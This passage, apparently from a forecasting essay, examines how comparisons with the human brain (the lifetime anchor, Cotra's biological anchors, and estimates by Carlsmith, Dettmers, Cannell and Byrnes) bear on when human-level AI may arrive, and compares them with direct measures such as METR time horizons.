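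Emulation could still come before human-level AI if AI progress stalled or governments stopped it, while specialised tools kept improving. Tracing software, for example, doesn't need human-level intelligence. But these tools help least with measuring how living synapses change, and researchers may not solve that problem even by the late 2040s. Human-level AI built by other means wouldn't need those measurements.

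## What each view implies for AI timelines

The brain shows that a physical system can have human-level intelligence. Each view of the brain supports an argument that machines can have it too, but neither argument is enough to predict when that might happen.

### Two arguments from the brain's existence

One argument starts from the claim that the brain is a deep learning system. Brains have human-level intelligence, so a deep learning system can have it. The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends on what "deep learning" means:

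- *Class of models*: some large layered network, with the right weights, would be as capable as a person. Training might never find those weights.
- *Way of learning*: gradient descent can find such weights, at least when it starts with a brain's architecture and innate teaching signals and has a childhood to learn from.
- *Recipe*: a fairly simple architecture can get there with enough data and computation.

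AI companies are betting on the recipe, but the comparison with the brain is weakest there because evolution built so much into the brain. Even if the brain did fit the recipe, that would show only that some network can match the brain, not that any particular network can. A network without hidden units can't learn exclusive-or by gradient descent, for example, because no set of weights would let it compute the function. A transformer could similarly lack something that a brain has, even if both learn in the same way.

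The other argument is that a computer could simulate a brain, so some program could have human-level intelligence. This holds even if the brain uses a learning rule that no engineer has thought of. But the program might have to track every ion channel, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that such a simulation could take up to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. We can't infer from this argument whether a simpler program exists, or when anyone will find it. Schons's date for a human emulation, the late 2040s, is based on the expected cost of scanning and computing, not on the fact that emulation is possible.

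Both arguments were as sound in 1986, when backpropagation was new, as they are now. Brains haven't changed since then, but computers, datasets and network designs have, so a forecast needs premises about those.

People can also cite the brain in support of opposite forecasts. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steve Byrnes uses the human brain as an existence proof for a kind of AI very different from today's language models. The proof applies to whatever algorithm the brain uses, and people disagree about what that is. Even if the brain doesn't use deep learning, deep learning might still match its abilities, since different methods can produce the same results.

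### The 2018 argument about backpropagation

A 2018 LessWrong post tried to use the brain's learning rule to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. People still did better than deep learning at many things, such as playing football, or knowing that they shouldn't drive off a cliff without first having to try it. Deep learning might have been missing an important idea, a "secret sauce" that evolution had found. Or it might already have had the main ideas and needed only more engineering and computation, in which case human-level AI was probably closer.

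According to the post, finding out whether the brain uses backpropagation might settle the matter. If it does, then evolution and engineers found the same solution, and deep learning is probably on the right track. If the brain manages without it, and still learns from far fewer examples than deep learning does, on about as much power as a laptop uses, then evolution probably found something better.

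The second inference is valid only if evolution could have produced backpropagation, so the post distinguishes four cases. The comparisons in the middle column come from the post.

| Backpropagation in brains | Comparison | Implication for timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Biologically impossible | Nerve signals faster than light | Unclear, and there may be several secret sauces |
| Possible, but unlikely to evolve | Animals with wheels | Unclear, for the same reason |
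| Could easily have evolved, but didn't | Humans with wings or fins | Long, because there is probably a secret sauce |
| What brains actually do | Humans with legs | Short, because there is probably no secret sauce |

The forecast of long timelines depends on the assumption that brains would have evolved to use backpropagation if it had been available and better than the alternatives. But the best method for neurons might not be the best for computer chips. A chip can reuse its forward weights in the backward pass with almost no overhead, whereas a brain would have to solve the weight transport problem. That problem alone could have kept backpropagation from evolving, and engineers would still be right to use it.

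One commenter pointed out that backpropagation is only a way of calculating a gradient, and that a distributed system such as a market may have better ways. On this view, the important question is whether the brain uses gradient descent, however it calculates the gradient. The post's author agreed that this was the crux, but didn't know of another efficient method that a brain might use. Changing the question makes a big difference to the forecast, because the experiments on the cortex are evidence against a backward pass that moves from layer to layer, but hardly any evidence against gradient descent in general.

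Another commenter thought the post put too much weight on learning rules and too little on how a system represents what it knows. Ordinary convolutional networks and Geoffrey Hinton's "capsule networks" both train by backpropagation, but Hinton designed the capsules to represent three-dimensional objects more like people do. Similarly, children might learn grammar by backpropagation and still depend on innate knowledge. Someone else expected several secret sauces, including one for long-term memory.

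I find this line of objection the most damaging, and some arithmetic shows why.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that deep learning is missing a major idea. Suppose also that the brain has an 80% chance of using gradient descent if nothing is missing, and a 50% chance if something is, because the missing idea might concern memory or architecture rather than the learning rule. Finding out that the brain uses gradient descent would then raise the chance that nothing is missing from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. The discovery could settle the question only if any missing idea had to be a learning rule.

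One commenter in the discussion also argued for short timelines without mentioning brains. They thought that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, software tools and data of 2017, could get close to the state of the art in about three years. If so, progress had depended more on better computers than on new ideas.

### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor uses the amount of computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood to estimate how much is needed to train human-level AI.

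The usual starting point is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. One method counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform tasks as well as a person, and gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. For example, if 100 trillion synapses each receive one spike per second, and each spike takes ten operations, the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he wrote that it is "more likely than not" that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough.

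Carlsmith's figure is for matching what a brain can do. Schons's estimate for simulating a human brain with very simple neurons is 10,000 times higher.

The rest of the calculation is short:

- Thirty years: about 10⁹ seconds
- Lifetime anchor: 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP
- Training GPT-4: about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the anchor
- Training xAI's Grok 4: about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the anchor

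Outsiders estimated the figures for the two models, but the estimates would have to be much too high for the true values to fall below the anchor. Neither model could do everything an educated adult can, which has at least three possible explanations.

The brain's learning algorithm may be more efficient than deep learning, which would fit how few words children need to learn language. If so, companies have had enough computing power for human-level AI for years and lack only the algorithm.

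Carlsmith's central estimate may also be too low. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of the range above, the anchor would be 10²⁶ FLOP, which is five times GPT-4's training compute and one fifth of Grok 4's. The anchor also leaves out any computation needed to replace evolution's role in shaping the brain's design.

Or the two totals may not be comparable. A language model trains on far more subjects than any person studies, but it isn't trained to control a body. AI might come to do most human work in a different way from the brain, which could take far more or far less computation than a brain uses.

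The evidence doesn't clearly favor one of these explanations. Word counts support the first, but they leave out the rest of a child's experience. The small ELM neurons are a reason to doubt that each biological neuron needs vastly more computation than Carlsmith allowed for, though they imitated only one type of cell.

### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra used the lifetime anchor in her 2020 report on "biological anchors", but gave it a weight of only 5%. She estimated how much computation human-level AI would need and how fast the available computation was growing, then found the year when enough would be available. She combined several estimates of the requirement. The largest, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, was for all the computation animals' brains did over the course of evolution.

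Cotra also multiplied the lifetime anchor by about 1,000, because deep networks needed more data than a person sees in a lifetime and human technology often uses energy less efficiently than its natural counterpart. This raises the anchor to 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly twice the estimate for Grok 4. Even with this adjustment, she thought the anchor was probably too low. In 2019, 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $10 million, and DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar had already used 10²³. If 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, she reasoned, some rich company would probably have built human-level AI already.

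This is good evidence that the algorithms of 2019 can't reach human-level AI with so little compute. But as Byrnes (2021) replies in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, it isn't evidence about an algorithm nobody has discovered.

Byrnes also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts some inefficiency twice. He assumes a computer performs 5 billion FLOP per joule, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times as much power as a brain uses. The translation from neurons to FLOP therefore already includes much of the inefficiency of chips. He is right about hardware, but part of Cotra's factor accounts for the extra data that deep networks need, which the translation doesn't cover.

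Cotra's report estimated that human-level AI would most likely arrive in the 2050s. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says this no longer seems plausible, and that the main mistake was in the forecast of algorithmic progress, not in anything about brains. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but later data from the research group Epoch indicated 200%. She had relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, and said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

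The combined effect of more computation and better algorithms is called effective compute. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A 2025 review by John Crox put the real figure at 10.7. Alexander describes the distance to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude, so with steady growth from 2020:

- At 3.6 times a year: 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years, or 2042
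- At 10.7 times a year: 12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years, or 2032

The full models gave similar dates. Davidson's median was 2043, and Crox got 2030 when he put the newer figures into Davidson's model.

By the same arithmetic, the biological part of the forecast matters little while growth is this fast. If human-level AI needs 1,000 times more computation than expected, it arrives about three years later at the higher growth rate and about five years later at the lower one. The mistake about growth changed the forecast by ten years. But companies can't multiply their spending on computers indefinitely. If effective compute grew by only 50% a year, the same factor of 1,000 would add 17 years, so which anchor was right would matter a great deal.

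Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the ones Alexander now considers typical. Marius Hobbhahn, who reviewed it two years later, thought it was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as algorithmic progress. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* describes another way to handle such uncertainty. In a report the commenter once wrote, different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than 1,000 times apart, so the commenter said so in the introduction and concentrated on mapping possible paths.

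### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, rejected in 2021 the use of the brain's computation to predict when human-level AI will arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That prediction is plainly absurd to us because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know less about that difference.

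He adds that the amount of computation needed falls as people learn more about how to build AI. A forecaster would need to know how fast that knowledge will grow and how much computation each level of knowledge saves. Unlike the growth of computing power, neither has been graphed.

Earlier forecasts give Yudkowsky some support. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the retina that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. Yudkowsky reads Moravec as forecasting human-level AI around 2010, when Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed. Supercomputers did reach it by then, but no one had built human-level AI.

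The comparison with watts is a strong argument against assuming that AI will most likely need as much computation as a brain uses. It doesn't show that computation is irrelevant, because the abilities of deep networks have improved fairly predictably with the computation used to train them, and they have no similar relationship with watts.

Yudkowsky also expected that if deep learning was going to take until 2050, researchers would find a new approach long before then. Alexander points out that no such approach had appeared by early 2026, and that progress had come from deep learning, the approach Cotra modelled. Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier date now looks more accurate than Cotra's median, but mainly because deep learning improved faster than she expected.

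### Similar views of the brain, different dates

Someone can think the brain resembles a deep network and still expect long timelines. In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that a single neuron works much like a small convolutional network. He took this as a sign that deep learning was on the right path, but also as a reason to expect very long timelines.

Dettmers treated each neuron's dendrites as a set of filters and calculated that the brain performs at least 10²¹ FLOP/s. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on a test he considered realistic, so computers would have to double in speed about 21 times to match the brain. At one doubling every three years, this would take until 2078. He thought 2037 was possible if Moore's law held, but he considered a date after 2080 more realistic. He also called it naive to think that general intelligence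 could need much less computation than a brain.

Over 30 years, Dettmers's estimate of the brain's computation comes to 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times the figure for training Grok 4. Models trained with far less now write fluent text and working programs, which his argument gave little reason to expect by this date. His forecast was about matching the whole brain, so it hasn't strictly failed. But he assumed an artificial system would have to repeat the work done inside each neuron, and progress since then suggests this isn't necessary for many of the abilities people care about.

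Jacob Cannell started from a similar comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. In 2022 he proposed that the abilities of well-designed brains and networks depend mainly on the total computation they use while learning. He estimated this at 10¹⁷ operations for a honeybee, 2 × 10²² for a raven, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 10²⁵ for a human. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2032 at about 75%, based on the growth in training computation.

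Cannell thinks our brains are enlarged primate brains with a long childhood, and that language lets each person learn from earlier generations. He doesn't think human brains have a special design, because our ancestors separated from other apes too recently for much new architecture to evolve.

Training GPT-4 took about twice the computation Cannell estimated for a human, so on his estimates a shortage of training computation no longer explains why an AI system falls short of a person. Cannell had allowed for this by saying that some new algorithms might be needed, and that computation limits ability without guaranteeing it. He also listed the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, with 5 × 10²⁸ operations and no intelligence. These exceptions are sensible, but they make his model harder to test. His ranking of intelligence adds to the difficulty because it depends on judgements such as placing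 a *Minecraft*-playing program between a cat and a raven.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defends the lifetime anchor without claiming that brains and networks work alike. He argues that the brain's complexity, efficiency and mystery are almost no evidence that human-level AI will be hard to build. Evolution tends to produce complicated and efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would do nearly as well. Birds are far more intricate than early aeroplanes, but people learned to fly soon after they had engines with enough power for their weight. He says our brains would look just as they do now even if a simple network ten times their size were enough for human-level AI.

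This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI must be far away because neuroscience is hard, but it is weaker support for a particular date. Engineers knew that flight depended on power and weight, while researchers still dispute whether intelligence depends on computation in the same way. Kokotajlo himself claims only weak evidence for the anchor.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has also compared AI to aeroplanes, but he doesn't expect large language models to reach human-level intelligence. A person can be confident that some deep network will reach it and still think the current ones won't.

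The table collects the forecasts. They don't all use the same definition of human-level AI, and Dettmers's dates are for hardware.

| Forecast | Made in | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dettmers | 2015 | 2037 at the earliest, more likely after 2080 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Median in the 2050s |
| Cotra, revised | 2022 | 2040 |
| Cannell | 2022 | About a 75% chance by 2032 |
| Davidson | 2023 | Median of 2043 |
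| Crox, using Davidson's model | 2025 | 2030 |

Alexander puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and says later dates come mainly from people who expect the current approach to fail.

### If the brain uses a different algorithm

The 2018 argument linked a missing secret sauce to long timelines. In his essay on the lifetime anchor, Byrnes shows why that link isn't reliable. He explores what would follow if the brain's learning algorithm were fundamentally different from deep learning but simple enough for people to understand once they found it, though he didn't fully endorse these assumptions at the time.

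On those assumptions, nobody can say when the discovery will come, but the steps after it could happen quickly. GPT-2 came seven years after AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. Byrnes guesses that a new algorithm would need three to six years, because the chips, money and trained engineers already exist. AlphaStar used 10²³ FLOP in 14 days of training, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the same speed would take 140 days. Byrnes thought there was more than a 25% chance that training would cost less than $10 million, and a similar chance that the whole process would take under ten years.

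*Foom & Doom 1* also predicts that the new kind of AI will need "frighteningly little training compute". That would make it hard to govern, since many more organisations could afford to train it.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects a smoother transition, because researchers would probably find a weak version of the new method first and combine it with language models, so its effects would blend into existing trends. The history of deep learning supports this, since backpropagation was useful for small problems decades before it produced anything like GPT-4. But if early versions of the method attract little attention, outside observers would get no more warning than if it had appeared all at once.

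Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* takes a position between these two. The commenter thinks that the cortex and transformers do roughly the same kind of thing, which is to build a large predictive model of the world. On this view, language models lack a counterpart to the structures below the cortex, which include Byrnes's steering subsystem. Human-level AI would then be a language model with important additions, and most of today's investment would still be useful.

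Even people who are sure that deep learning will fail can't rule out short AI timelines. Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a new paradigm might arrive soon. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *T* years has a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting another *t* years. Transformers are nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance that something equally important will appear within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning itself, which he dates to 16 years ago, it gives the same chance within about five years.

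The rule also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance will take more than 27 years, and the same chance that the next advance on the scale of deep learning will take more than 48. The new method would then need time to mature, and one advance might not be enough. Alexander's argument is a good reason not to take comfort in the lack of a breakthrough, but it still leaves long timelines plausible.

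### What brain comparisons add to direct measurements

In 2020, forecasters had little to go on besides comparisons with the brain. GPT-3 was so far from doing a person's job that its performance was little help in predicting when a later model would. Forecasters can now measure how well AI systems do real work and extrapolate from that, without estimating how many FLOP it takes to match a neuron.

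The best-known measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Its *time horizon* is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 METR estimated the leading model's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Alexander reports a guess by the AI Futures team that AI would seriously speed up its own development once its horizon reached a few weeks to a few months. The team estimated in April 2026 that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to 160, or four working weeks, in 3.3 doublings, which would take 13 to 15 months.

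This calculation doesn't depend on whether the brain is a deep learning system, but it has its own weaknesses. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few long tasks. Alexander warns that the horizon needed in practice might correspond to a very different number on METR's scale. A system could also do well on self-contained tasks but be unable to learn a job over several months, as a new employee does.

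Direct measurements of existing models are better than brain comparisons for predicting how the current approach will progress over the next few years. The lifetime anchor has lost most of its value for that purpose, because training runs have already passed it. Brain comparisons are more useful for judging possible advances that those measurements can't predict. The brain keeps learning throughout life, and it learns a language from relatively few words. If engineers found out how to build systems that do the same, progress could become much faster than the current trend.
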